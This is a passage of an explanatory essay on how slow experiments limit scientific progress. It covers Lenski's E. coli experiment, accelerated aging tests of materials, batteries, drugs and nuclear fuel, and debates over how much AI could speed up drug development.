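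It is also unclear how closely the treated cells resemble neurons that matured naturally. A drug might speed up one feature, such as the growth of long branches, but not others. The laboratory tried to avoid this by screening for compounds that changed several features together. In *Microglia Mitochondria Support Neuronal Maturation via Metabolic and Transcriptional Reprogramming*, researchers gave neurons extra mitochondria from the brain's immune cells and found much higher oxygen-based energy production after a week. This increase is a sign of maturity, but it does not show that the neurons work like adult ones.

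The treatment may even interfere with what researchers want to study. Mutations in EHMT1, one of the enzymes that Ciceri and colleagues blocked, cause a syndrome with intellectual disability, so blocking the enzyme to get older neurons sooner could introduce changes that look like a developmental disorder. Researchers could check for this by comparing treated neurons with untreated ones that matured at the normal pace.

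### Lenski's long-term evolution experiment

Questions about evolution can take thousands of generations to answer. On 24 February 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from nearly identical bacteria. According to Fox and Lenski's *From Here to Eternity* (2015), someone moves 1% of each culture into fresh liquid every day and freezes a sample every 75 days. After each transfer, the bacteria go through about 6.7 generations, multiplying a hundredfold, before their glucose runs out.

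The populations had passed 68,000 generations by 2019, according to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*. Mice would need about 13,000 years to go through that many. The same review notes that the bacteria were still adapting after 61,500 generations, although biologists might once have expected them to stop improving after a few thousand. A one-year experiment could not have shown this, however many flasks it used.

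The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. One of the 12 populations evolved the ability to do so after more than 30,000 generations, which would take at least 12 years at this pace. Lenski's group then thawed older samples and let them evolve again. They found no cells that could eat citrate among 8.4 trillion of the original strain, but bacteria from generation 20,000 onwards were more likely to evolve the ability. An earlier mutation had apparently made the later step possible. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* calls this historical contingency, meaning that a mutation helps only because of earlier ones.

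Parallel populations show which changes happen repeatedly and which are rare. Lenski might have found a citrate eater sooner with more than 12 populations, since each one was another chance for the necessary mutations. But the mutations would still have had to arise and spread one after another. Similarly, adding patients to a trial doesn't shorten the lag before the treatment takes effect.

Frozen samples let researchers restart the experiment after an accident, compare bacteria with their own ancestors and repeat a chosen period many times. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* used such samples to investigate why the bacteria that could not eat citrate died out after living alongside the citrate eaters for more than 10,000 generations. But the samples preserve only past populations, so to learn what the populations will be like 10,000 generations from now,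 researchers have to keep transferring them for about four years.

The time needed to get the citrate result depends on the question. In 2016 researchers in Idaho grew *E. coli* with citrate as its main food and isolated 46 independent citrate-eating mutants, some after as few as 12 generations. An experiment to test only whether *E. coli* could evolve this ability could therefore have taken weeks. Lenski's experiment showed how the ability arose in bacteria that had another food and were under less pressure to use citrate.

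Researchers could also make the bacteria divide faster by feeding them continuously. At 20 minutes per generation, 68,000 generations would take less than three years. However, Lenski's bacteria run out of food every day and have to survive until the next transfer. Continuous feeding would remove that challenge and favour different mutations, so researchers would be studying a different question.

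## Accelerated aging of materials and components

Engineers who overheat a component to make it wear out sooner may change what they are studying, as continuous feeding would in Lenski's experiment. They often have little choice, because many products outlast any practical test. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) describes a communications satellite whose builders have eight months to test parts that must work for 10 or 15 years. To go through that much aging during the test, the parts would have to age at least 15 times faster than normal.

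The simplest way to speed up a test is to use the product more often. Escobar and Meeker calculate that a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week would last about 10 months at 112 loads a week. This assumes that only the number of loads matters. Meeker warns elsewhere against ignoring idle time. If the bearing also rusts between washes, it has only a fourteenth of the usual time to rust during the test.

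Many parts are already in use all day, so engineers have to raise the temperature, humidity, voltage or load instead.

### How an accelerated life test works

1. Engineers choose a stress, such as heat, that speeds up the process they expect to cause failure.
2. They test groups of parts at several levels of that stress, all above normal, until enough parts have failed.
3. They fit a formula that relates lifetime to stress.
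4. They use the formula to calculate the lifetime at normal stress, where they have seen few failures or none.

For heat, the formula is usually the Arrhenius equation, which describes how chemical reactions speed up as the temperature rises. The acceleration factor is the number of times faster a part ages in the test than in normal use. Govan, in *Accelerated Life Testing*, gives it as

AF = exp[(Eₐ/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

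- Eₐ is the activation energy, the barrier that the reaction has to overcome, in electronvolts (eV). Heating has a larger effect on reactions with higher barriers.
- k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin.
- T_use and T_test are the temperatures in normal use and in the test, in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15).

Suppose a part normally works at 25 °C (298.15 K) and engineers test it at 85 °C (358.15 K). The difference between 1/298.15 and 1/358.15 is 0.000562. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, Eₐ/k is about 8,124 K. The product of the two is 4.56, and its exponential, the Arrhenius acceleration factor, is about 96.

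| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Normal use represented by 1,000 hours at 85 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 eV | 50 | 5.7 years |
| 0.7 eV | 96 | 11 years |
| 0.8 eV | 184 | 21 years |

An error of 0.1 eV in the activation energy roughly halves or doubles the predicted life. Companies often assume this energy instead of measuring it, and ReliaWiki's *Arrhenius Relationship* notes that the assumed value alone then determines the acceleration factor. The chip maker Analog Devices assumes 0.7 eV. Its *Details of Reliability Calculations* gives a factor of 77 between 125 °C and 55 °C, so a 1,000-hour test at 125 °C represents about nine years at 55 °C. If the true activation energy were 0.6 eV, the same test would represent less than five years.

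### How many failures are enough?

To measure the activation energy, engineers need lifetimes at two or more temperatures. Suppose the median part lasts 3,000 hours at 85 °C and 900 hours at 105 °C. The Arrhenius equation gives an activation energy of 0.70 eV and a median life of 33 years at 25 °C. If the median at 105 °C were 1,000 hours, the activation energy would be 0.64 eV and the predicted life 22 years.

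A difference of 100 hours in the test lowers the prediction by 11 years because 25 °C is far outside the tested range. On the equation's 1/T scale, the gap between 25 °C and 85 °C is almost four times the gap between the two test temperatures.

Random variation in when parts fail adds to the uncertainty. Suppose about two-thirds of the parts at each temperature fail between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median life. With ten failures at each temperature, the 95% range around the 33-year estimate would be about 5 to 220 years. With 100 at each, it would be about 18 to 61 years. Testing at a third temperature would let engineers check whether the results follow the equation, since a straight line will always fit two points.

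Even when no part fails in a test, Analog Devices uses a statistical formula to calculate the highest failure rate compatible with the results. If 1,000 chips all survive 1,000 hours at 125 °C, the test represents a combined 77 million hours of normal use, and the 90% upper bound is about 30 failures per billion hours. As with the rule of three for side effects, testing more chips lowers the bound. But the calculation assumes a constant failure rate, so it can't rule out that the chips start to wear out in year 12.

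### Humidity, temperature swings and creep

For corrosion, engineers often multiply the Arrhenius factor by a humidity factor, (RH_test/RH_use)ⁿ, where RH is relative humidity and *n* is typically about 3. Raising the humidity from 50% to 85% then speeds up failure by another factor of about five.

Repeated heating and cooling causes cracks because materials expand by different amounts. The Coffin–Manson model gives the acceleration factor per cycle as (ΔT_test/ΔT_use)ᵐ, where ΔT is the size of the temperature swing and *m* is about 2 for many solders. A thousand swings of 100 degrees therefore represent 6,250 swings of 40 degrees, or 17 years of use at one swing a day. At one swing an hour, the test takes six weeks. However, solder also deforms slowly while it is hot, and a fast test gives it less time to deform.

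This slow deformation under a steady load is called creep, and it limits the life of turbine blades and boiler pipes. Engineers often combine temperature and time to rupture in the Larson–Miller parameter:

P = T(C + log₁₀ t)

*T* is the temperature in kelvins, *t* is the time to rupture in hours, and *C* is a constant, usually about 20 for steels. For a given load, *P* should be the same at every temperature. If a pipe bursts after about 200 hours at 650 °C, *P* is about 20,600, so an identical pipe under the same load should last about 100,000 hours (11 years) at 550 °C.

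If the right value of *C* is 18, the same test implies less than seven years. A longer test at 600 °C would reduce this error but would take about five months instead of eight days. Short tests have also overestimated the later strength of some high-chromium steels, because the fine particles that strengthen them slowly turn into other compounds during years of service.

### Failures that a hot test hides

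Suppose a part can fail in two ways. At 85 °C, a seal breaks down after 1,000 hours and a joint corrodes through after 5,000. Every part in the test fails because of its seal, and with an activation energy of 0.7 eV the seal should last 11 years at 25 °C. But if the corrosion has an activation energy of only 0.3 eV, cooling the part to 25 °C slows it only sevenfold. The joint will then fail after four years, even though it never failed in the test.

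High stress can also cause failures that would never occur in actual use. Escobar and Meeker cite a company that made a costly effort to eliminate one such failure. NASA therefore requires that the higher stress in an accelerated test produce the same failure mechanisms as normal use.

Crossing a physical threshold can break this rule suddenly. A plastic with a glass transition at 70 °C is rigid at 25 °C and rubbery at 85 °C, so a test at 85 °C would not show how the rigid plastic ages. Melting is an even clearer limit. Testing more samples at 85 °C would not help in either case, but testing at 60 °C might, though it would take longer.

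Some companies test products far beyond normal conditions to find weak points in a design. These tests can be very useful, but they cannot show how long the product will last. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* describes attempts to demonstrate reliability by exposing a few units to one extreme stress. With data from only one stress level, engineers cannot estimate how lifetime changes as the stress falls.

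### Solar panels that cracked after four years

Stresses can also combine to cause damage that none of them causes alone. Solar panel makers learned this from AAA, a polyamide-based backsheet (the plastic film that insulates the back of a panel) that was cheaper and easier to recycle than older films. *Towards validation of combined-accelerated stress testing through failure analysis* (Owen-Bellini, Moffitt and colleagues, 2021) reports that AAA backsheets began cracking after as little as four years outdoors, and that more than 90% failed within seven. About 12 gigawatts of panels had them, or 40 million panels if each produced 300 watts. Owners typically had to replace the whole panel because cracked backsheets can cause electric shocks, and the backsheet's manufacturer went bankrupt.

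Standard certification tests had not produced these cracks. *Correlation of Advanced Accelerated Stress Testing with Polyamide-Based Photovoltaic Backsheet Field-Failures* explains that the tests lacked the necessary combination or sequence of stresses. Ultraviolet light made the film brittle, and mechanical stress, especially from shrinking in the cold, then cracked it. Neither stress alone would have cracked the film, which was tough enough to stretch before ultraviolet light made it brittle.

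Owen-Bellini and colleagues exposed miniature solar panels to ultraviolet light, humidity, water spray, mechanical pressure and temperatures from −20 to 90 °C in a single test. After 184 days, one panel had cracked, and its backsheet had undergone the same chemical changes as backsheets from the field. But its cracks ran over the metal ribbons that connect the solar cells, whereas some field panels had cracked between the cells.

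The test reproduced at least four years of damage in 184 days, which is about eight times faster than outdoor exposure. It avoids any stress that a panel would not meet outdoors, which makes its results more believable but limits its speed. At the same rate, a panel meant to last 25 years would need a three-year test. A different sequence of stresses that also reproduced backsheet failures took about nine months, according to PVEL's *Accelerated Testing Reproducing Backsheet Field Observations* (2019).

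The engineers who developed these tests already knew how AAA had failed. Tests of another backsheet material, PVDF, were less successful. pv magazine's *Putting polyvinylidene-fluoride backsheets to the test* (2022) reports that researchers compared laboratory samples with two panels that had spent about seven years in Arizona and western India. Neither single stresses nor sequences of stresses closely reproduced the degradation in those panels, although one sequence revealed weaknesses in the material.

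Raising the stress shortens the wait only if engineers know what causes the failure and the cause stays the same in the test. To confirm this, they need parts that have aged at normal speed, much as researchers can validate a surrogate endpoint only in trials that also ran long enough to measure the clinical endpoint.

### Drug shelf life

Drugmakers collect real-time data alongside the accelerated test. For a new synthetic drug, FDA's *Q1 Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025), a draft agreed through ICH, recommends that the application include 12 months of data under normal storage conditions and six months under accelerated conditions, from at least three batches. For a drug kept at room temperature, the two conditions are usually 25 °C and 40 °C, with higher humidity in the hotter test. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the heat alone speeds up degradation 3.7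 times, so six months at 40 °C represents about 22 months at 25 °C.

Companies base a drug's shelf life on real-time data, not on the hot samples alone. If the hot samples change little, the company may extend the trend in its real-time data, usually by no more than 12 months according to Qalitex. A company with 12 months of good real-time data could therefore claim a shelf life of two years. It then has to keep testing samples for the full two years, even if the drug is already on sale.

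The rules are stricter for biological drugs such as antibodies. Weak bonds hold these molecules in shape, and heat can damage the molecules in ways that refrigerated storage would not. The draft does not allow companies to base a biological drug's shelf life on accelerated data. Unless a company can justify another approach, it needs real-time data for the full period, so a two-year shelf life requires two years of storage.

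Better modelling might shorten this wait, but the draft ICH Q1 guideline is ambiguous about how far companies can rely on it. GMP Publishing (2025) quotes the draft's comment that advanced modelling is "not intended to replace long-term stability studies" and argues that this contradicts a passage allowing greater extrapolation. ICH published the final guideline with several changes on 26 November 2026, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026), and regulators can now put it into effect.

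Storage tests should rarely delay a drug that needs a long phase 3 trial, because the company can run both at once. They are more likely to delay a drug like sotorasib, whose decisive trial results took only 1.2 years.

### Predicting battery life from early cycles

A battery's cycle life is the number of times it can charge and discharge before its capacity falls to 80% of the rated value. Measuring it can take months or years, according to *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025). Researchers have tried to shorten the test by predicting cycle life from the first cycles, which does not require raising the stress on the battery.

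In 2019 Kristen Severson and colleagues predicted the cycle life of lithium iron phosphate cells from voltage measurements over the first 100 cycles, before most of the cells had lost much capacity. *Battery Lifetime Prediction using Data-driven Modeling Approaches* (2026) reports that the study covered 124 cells and had a test error of 9.1%. The next year Peter Attia and colleagues used early predictions to search through 224 ways of fast-charging a battery. An algorithm chose which ones to test next, and the team identified good ones in 16 days. Testing every option to the end of the battery's life would have taken more than 500 days. The team saved time both by stopping each test early and by running fewer tests.

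More recent studies need less data or cover more varied conditions. *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (2025) predicted cell life from estimates of the cells' physical state over the first 50 cycles, with an error of 6.4% for the average life of 37 groups of cells and 9.1% for individual cells.

*Lie Generator Networks Extract EIS-Grade Battery Diagnostics from Pulse Relaxation Data* (2026) covers 374 battery cells aged under 207 patterns of use. It predicts their later condition from how quickly the voltage settles after a short pulse of current. With data from the first seven check-ups, the error was 9.1%, compared with 9.5% for predictions based on capacity. The pulses took 4.7 minutes in total and the capacity tests took 42 hours, so the paper claims a 540-fold reduction in diagnostic time. But the cells still had to go through all the cycling before the seventh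 check-up, so the prediction would arrive less than two days sooner. The main benefit of shorter check-ups is that the same equipment can test more batteries.

These models also have to learn from batteries already tested for most of their lives. *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* identifies scarce and inconsistent data as an obstacle to prediction across battery types. For a completely new chemistry, researchers may have to run the long tests first.

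Batteries also age when nobody uses them. This calendar aging depends on time, temperature and charge level. A laboratory can run 1,000 one-hour cycles in six weeks, but a car owner who charges twice a week takes almost ten years to run as many. Suppose the cycling alone removes 10% of the capacity, and calendar aging removes 3% times the square root of the number of years. The laboratory would measure a loss of about 11%, while the owner's battery would lose more than 19% and nearly reach the end of its rated life.

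*Battery Lifetime Prediction using Data-driven Modeling Approaches* criticises the 2019 method for not predicting battery life in years. To predict life in years, researchers have to study stored batteries as well as cycled ones. They can speed up calendar aging by storing batteries warm, but they need to show that the same reactions dominate at room temperature.

### Testing materials for nuclear reactors

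Nuclear fuel has to withstand years of radiation and heat, and qualifying a new fuel has traditionally taken 20 years or more. A single conventional irradiation test can take up to eight years. The US Department of Energy says a method called FAST could deliver equivalent results in less than two years.

FAST uses thinner fuel rods. The temperature difference between a rod's centre and surface is proportional to the fission rate per unit of volume multiplied by the square of the radius. A rod half as thick can therefore run at four times that rate with the same temperature difference, and undergo eight years' worth of fissions in two years.

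Some processes in nuclear fuel don't speed up when the fission rate rises. Gas still needs time to move through the fuel, and the metal tube around it still needs time to creep. In *Role of Accelerated Burnup Irradiation Testing in Support of Accelerated Fuel Qualification*, Nelson, Adorno Lopes and colleagues (2026) write that the basic idea of testing at higher fission rates has been familiar for decades, but that nobody had spelled out how to use it to qualify a fuel.

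The Department of Energy estimates that FAST and MiniFuel, a related method that uses tiny fuel samples, could halve the total time needed for qualification. By Amdahl's law, a fourfold speed-up in testing would halve the total time if one-third of the original time could not be shortened.

Modelling could reduce the number of slow tests. Miller, Johnson and colleagues (2026) combine simulations, machine learning and old irradiation data to decide which tests of complete fuel are worth running. Yacout and Back (2026) simulate tests of fuel for a fast reactor, which uses high-energy neutrons. They propose checking parts of their models in a reactor that uses slower neutrons, because testing with fast neutrons alone may take much longer.

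Ion beams can save far more time in tests of structural metals. Engineers measure radiation damage in displacements per atom, the average number of times radiation has knocked each atom out of place. Parts of some advanced reactors would have to withstand 200 displacements per atom, a dose that can take more than a decade to reach in a test reactor. An ion beam that causes 0.001 displacements per atom each second would reach it in 2.3 days.

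However, ion beams usually damage only a layer a few micrometres deep, too thin for ordinary strength tests. The metal also has much less time to repair itself between hits. Researchers often heat it to speed up the repair, but the right temperature for one kind of damage may be wrong for another. Ion beams are therefore most useful for ruling out weak alloys and for studying damage that researchers can compare with the damage in metal from real reactors.

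Even after a new nuclear fuel passes tests in research reactors, its developer usually has to test it in a power station. Nuclear Engineering International describes lead test assemblies, which run in commercial reactors, as the final stage before a company can sell the fuel. Fuel typically stays in such a reactor for four to six years, so testing it over a full working life takes that long.

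## How fixed delays limit what AI could speed up

If a new nuclear fuel cracks after four years in a power station, its developer has to change the design and wait again. Much research on drugs and materials goes in rounds like this: researchers think about what to try, run an experiment and use the result to plan the next one. A simple model gives the total time:

project time = rounds × (thinking time + experiment time)

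Suppose a project needs six rounds, each with one year of thinking and a two-year experiment.

| Change | Rounds | Thinking per round | Experiment per round | Project time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 year | 2 years | 18 years |
| Thinking takes no time | 6 | 0 | 2 years | 12 years |
| Experiments take half as long | 6 | 1 year | 1 year | 12 years |
| Two rounds are enough | 2 | 1 year | 2 years | 6 years |
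| Two rounds, and thinking takes no time | 2 | 0 | 2 years | 4 years |

Instant thinking would save the six years the project spends on thinking, and by Amdahl's law, faster thinking can never save more than that while the project still needs six two-year experiments. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) makes the same point about drugs, arguing that once AI finds promising molecules quickly, testing and approval limit how fast drugs can be developed. But getting the answer in two rounds of experiments instead of six would save 12 years, even if nobody thinks faster.

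Better thinking could reduce the number of attempts a project needs by making each one more likely to succeed. Raising the chance of success from one in six to one in two would cut the average number of attempts from six to two. Teslo puts the success rate of drugs entering human trials at about 10%, so a company that tried one drug at a time would need about ten attempts on average.

Running projects in parallel produces more results but does not bring the first one sooner if every project needs six rounds that build on one another. A hundred such projects would all finish in year 18. Parallel work helps more when attempts fail through bad luck. If ten teams each test an unrelated drug with a one in six chance of working, there is an 84% chance that at least one drug works in the first round. The time AI could save therefore depends heavily on how often researchers must see one result before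 they can plan the next experiment.

### Amodei's compressed century

In his 2024 essay, Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can direct laboratory work remotely, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Extra intelligence may help as little as extra pilots would help an air force that is short of planes, so he lists five limits that would still hold this AI back.

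- Cells, animals and equipment work at their own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people restrict what researchers can do.
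- Physical laws set limits that nobody can break.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. He thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year, often tools such as CRISPR or genome sequencing. He argues that these discoveries depend mainly on ingenuity, because the same few people often make several of them and many could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial DNA behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. He reasons that if AI made such discoveries at least ten times as often, biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

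This is plausible for laboratory tools, because experiments on cells and bacteria often take days or weeks. But the CRISPR example probably overstates how much time better thinking could have saved, because researchers spent part of those 25 years running experiments to find out what the bacterial system did and how it cut DNA.

Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. He says that experiments and new equipment take a certain amount of time, and that researchers have to repeat the cycle an irreducible number of times to learn what they can't work out by logic. His argument corresponds to the rounds model with almost no thinking time.

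He is nevertheless open to the possibility of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years. The two views are compatible if most of the extra discoveries come from parallel projects, since there is no fixed limit on how many can run at once. However, a thousand years of progress would probably include much longer chains of dependent discoveries than a century would, and running more projects cannot shorten those chains.

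### One year for a drug?

Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug, he writes, adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need large trials to weigh the benefit against the harm. COVID-19 vaccines won approval in nine months, and he thinks it arguably should have taken about two. He allows roughly one year from start to finish for a drug that works really well, so even a few tries would fit easily into 5 to 10 years. But COVID-19 vaccines were unusually quick to test, because cases were common and protection appeared within weeks.

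Teslo quotes Amodei as speculating in a 2026 interview that trials will take one year. But in the published transcript, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, says "suppose it takes a year". Amodei says that trials will go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". Teslo's criticism still applies to Amodei's view, since the figure in Amodei's essay is close to one year.

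In the same interview, Amodei worries that AI will discover drugs faster than the approval system can handle them. He also points out that the wait continues after approval: COVID-19 vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the first vaccine.

### Teslo's reply

Teslo distinguishes a drug's chance of success from the speed of its trial. In the rounds model, the chance of success affects the number of rounds, and the speed of the trial is part of the experiment time. Raising the success rate from 10% to 50% would cut the average number of attempts from ten to two, which would save more time than making every trial twice as fast. But the trial of the drug that works would take just as long, unless the drug also had a larger effect.

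She also doubts that AI will become nearly certain about which drugs work without much more data from people. Today's models learn mostly from data on cells and animals. The human data would have to come more from small early trials, which researchers use to learn how a drug and a disease behave, than from the large later trials that confirm a benefit. A model that needs trial results to improve can improve only as fast as the trials produce them.

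Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* goes further, arguing that the necessary data can grow only at the pace of natural aging. It adds that AI is best at problems involving single molecules, which are the furthest removed from common diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's. The claim about data seems too pessimistic, because hospitals and long-running studies already hold decades of records and stored blood collected as people aged. Better analysis could extract more from these without waiting for more people to age, though they are much less useful for predicting the effects of a drug that works in a way nobody has tried before.

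Companies already tend to avoid long trials, and Teslo cites estimates that bringing a therapy to market one year sooner increases investment in research by 7 to 23%. If AI makes drug candidates plentiful, treatments for diseases that require long trials may fall further behind those for other diseases.

### Safety data

In *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*, podcast hosts Jacob Trefethen and Saloni Dattani discuss why people disagree so strongly about AI and medicine. Trefethen describes two common views. Many of his friends in San Francisco expect AI to work out the few experiments needed to prevent most illness. Many practising scientists think the main obstacles lie outside discovery, in side effects, costly trials, manufacturing and access to care. Trefethen says one person can hold both views.

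Safety data will probably be the hardest item on the scientists' list to speed up. More money can help with manufacturing and access, and a very effective drug can have a smaller trial, but neither would make a late harm appear sooner. AI could avoid the wait only by predicting the harm or designing a drug that doesn't cause it, and researchers would still need evidence that the prediction was right.

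### Could better tools replace slow experiments?

Some readers think Teslo underestimates what a much more capable AI could do. One, replying to her essay on the Asimov Press website, suggests that AI could invent accurate simulations or grow organs from a patient's own cells. If these methods gave answers 100 times faster than trials, and those answers were 99% certain to apply to people, the reader argues, the remaining trials might take only a couple of years. The reader adds that nobody would need a 15-year study if every patient with a chronic disease became perfectly healthy within a few months.

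The second argument is convincing for a drug's initial benefit. If nobody normally recovers from a disease and 20 out of 20 treated patients do, a long trial would add little evidence of that benefit. It could still be needed to find out whether the benefit lasts and whether late harms appear, such as the leukaemias that followed early gene therapies.

The 99% figure would be hard to establish. By the rule of three, a simulation would have to predict the results correctly for 300 drugs in a row before we could be 95% confident that it was wrong less than 1% of the time. At the rate the FDA approved innovative drugs in the 2010s, 300 approvals would take more than seven years. Failed drugs would also count as tests, and researchers could use old trials if the simulation's developers had kept those results out of the training data. Even then, a simulation with an excellent record on familiar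 kinds of drugs might fail on a new kind.

Dattani urges caution about such claims, quoting the biologist Claus Wilke, who recalls papers from the early 2000s that gave the impression that researchers had solved the design of new protein shapes. Researchers are still working on it more than 20 years later. AI has made great progress with proteins, but predicting what a drug will do to a whole person over several years is much harder.

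Commenters on Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong say he is too cautious. One argues that AI could put many times more intellectual work into each bottleneck than humanity has ever spent on any topic, so it is hard to rule out a way around it. Another expects humanlike robots to make experiments at least ten times faster than if AI had to work through people. Robots could do that where handling takes most of the time, but they would not make a mouse age faster. Amodei expects AI to build better AI, but thinks limits other than intelligence will keep the effect smaller than people might imagine.

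We cannot rule out a new method that makes today's slow experiments unnecessary. Genomic selection did this for dairy bulls, but it relied on decades of existing milk records, and a new method in medicine might first need years of data on patient outcomes.

### Is the economy too small?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* that the world economy is too small to support the technologies that could extend human life past 120, such as microscopic machines that repair cells. They think the debate about medical research misses this larger constraint, and they expect AI to help medicine most by doing work throughout the economy and building the industries these treatments would need.

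One of their examples is the MRI scanner. Nobody could have developed and mass-produced one in 1925, regardless of spending on medical research, because it needs supplies of liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and affordable computers, which arrived only in the 1970s. Another is penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered in 1928 but which reached large numbers of patients only after wartime investment in industrial fermentation in the 1940s.

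The examples show that industry can be on the critical path, but not that it usually is. A new osteoporosis pill would not need a new industry because, as Trefethen points out, manufacturers already know how to make small-molecule drugs, such as ordinary pills, very cheaply. A larger economy could pay for bigger trials of such a pill and more hospitals to run them, but it would not make the pill act sooner.

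Barnett and colleagues' company, Mechanize, builds training environments for AI that automates software engineering, so their conclusion suits their business. The conclusion could still be right about the most ambitious treatments, because those may depend on materials and machines that nobody can make yet.

### Facts and acceptable risk

Most of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers can find out whether simulations predict patients' results, how many failed attempts simulations prevent, and whether new drugs' effects are large enough to show in short trials. They can also compare how long treatments wait for factories with how long they wait for trials.

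How long to test a drug before releasing it also depends on how much risk people will accept. Approving Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine after two months would have meant vaccinating healthy people before its main trial had a result. People who agree on the likely lives saved and harms caused could still disagree about whether it is acceptable to expose people to a risk that a few more weeks of testing might reveal.

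Readers of Teslo's essay disagree in a similar way. One would accept some drugs that do not work very well in exchange for more drugs overall. Another fears that companies would use surrogate endpoints to advertise benefits that nobody had properly checked. Research could measure how often surrogates mislead, but people would still have to judge how many ineffective drugs are worth tolerating to get a good one sooner.

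### Three illustrations

The table applies the rounds model to three kinds of drug. It assumes that AI reduces the time for thinking and paperwork to zero and that each drug goes through human testing in one continuous trial. It leaves out regulatory review, mass production and follow-up for harms that appear after the trial. Each project has one to three rounds, so the differences between drugs come from the length of the waits. The durations are illustrative assumptions, not forecasts.

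| | Acute infection | Solid tumour | Aging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 3 to 6 months | 6 to 12 months | 0 to 4 years |
| Enrolment | 3 to 9 months | 6 to 12 months | 2 years |
| Wait for the outcome | 2 to 3 months | 6 to 24 months | 4 to 8 years |
| One round | 8 to 18 months | 1.5 to 4 years | 6 to 14 years |
| One to three rounds | 8 months to 4.5 years | 1.5 to 12 years | 6 to 42 years |
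| Complete rounds possible in ten years | 6 to 15 | 2 to 6 | 0 or 1 |

For the infection, patients recover or die within a month, and the rest of the wait is to check for early side effects. The range assumes patients are easy to find. Enrolment could take years for a rare infection or an outbreak that ends early.

The shorter wait for the tumour applies if regulators accept shrinkage after six months, and the longer one is for survival. If each round took the longest time in the table, three rounds would take 12 years. A company that measured shrinkage in two quick early rounds and survival only in the last could finish in seven years, provided that it had chosen the right drug based on shrinkage.

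In the six-year case for aging, a trial of an existing drug follows 7,000 people aged 70, and the drug immediately cuts their death rate by a fifth. In the 14-year case, a mouse lifespan study comes first, and the trial then follows 3,500 people. If the drug slowed aging gradually, even 14 years might not be enough.

Amodei's 5 to 10 years therefore leave time for many attempts against acute infections and a few against most solid tumours. Researchers could fully test an aging drug in people at most once, with no time left to use the result to design and test a better one. Amodei suggests that reliable aging biomarkers may be the most important thing such research needs. A biomarker that showed after a year whether a drug worked would completely change the last column, but the first trials to validate it would also have to wait for deaths or disease.

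He also lists doubling the human lifespan, to about 150 years, among the things AI might achieve in this period. Researchers might develop a drug that does this, but nobody could directly confirm within the period that it worked. No living person is known to be over 120, so nobody could reach 150 for about 30 more years.

### Software, mathematics and other fast fields

These delays need not slow research with quick experiments. Suppose a programmer spends eight hours writing a change and one hour testing it. If the writing took no time, each round would be nine times as fast, compared with 1.5 times in the example with two-year experiments. Mathematicians can also check a proof as soon as they have written it, although a long one may take a reader or a computer some time.

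Software development has other bottlenecks. Amodei estimated in the 2026 interview that coding models were speeding up work overall by perhaps 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. He mentioned Amdahl's law and said developers had to remove whatever still stopped AI from completing the whole process. But developers can test a new way of working within weeks or months, so the speed-up could keep growing quickly.

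Some work in biology and engineering is also fast. AI could help researchers discover many new enzymes or laboratory tools while the medicines based on them were still in trials. Engineers could redesign a solar panel quickly and test its power output the same day, but learning whether it lasts 25 years would take much longer.

Software and mathematics could therefore advance quickly for several years while few new medicines appear. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI*, a deliberately one-sided essay, argues that companies can change little about a drug's development once human testing begins. They cannot alter the molecule, and changing which patients may join can delay a trial by three to six months. At the current median of 8.3 years from first human test to approval, most drugs approved in 2030 will have entered human testing by about 2022,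 so a shortage of AI-designed cures in 2030 would be weak evidence about how well AI can design drugs.
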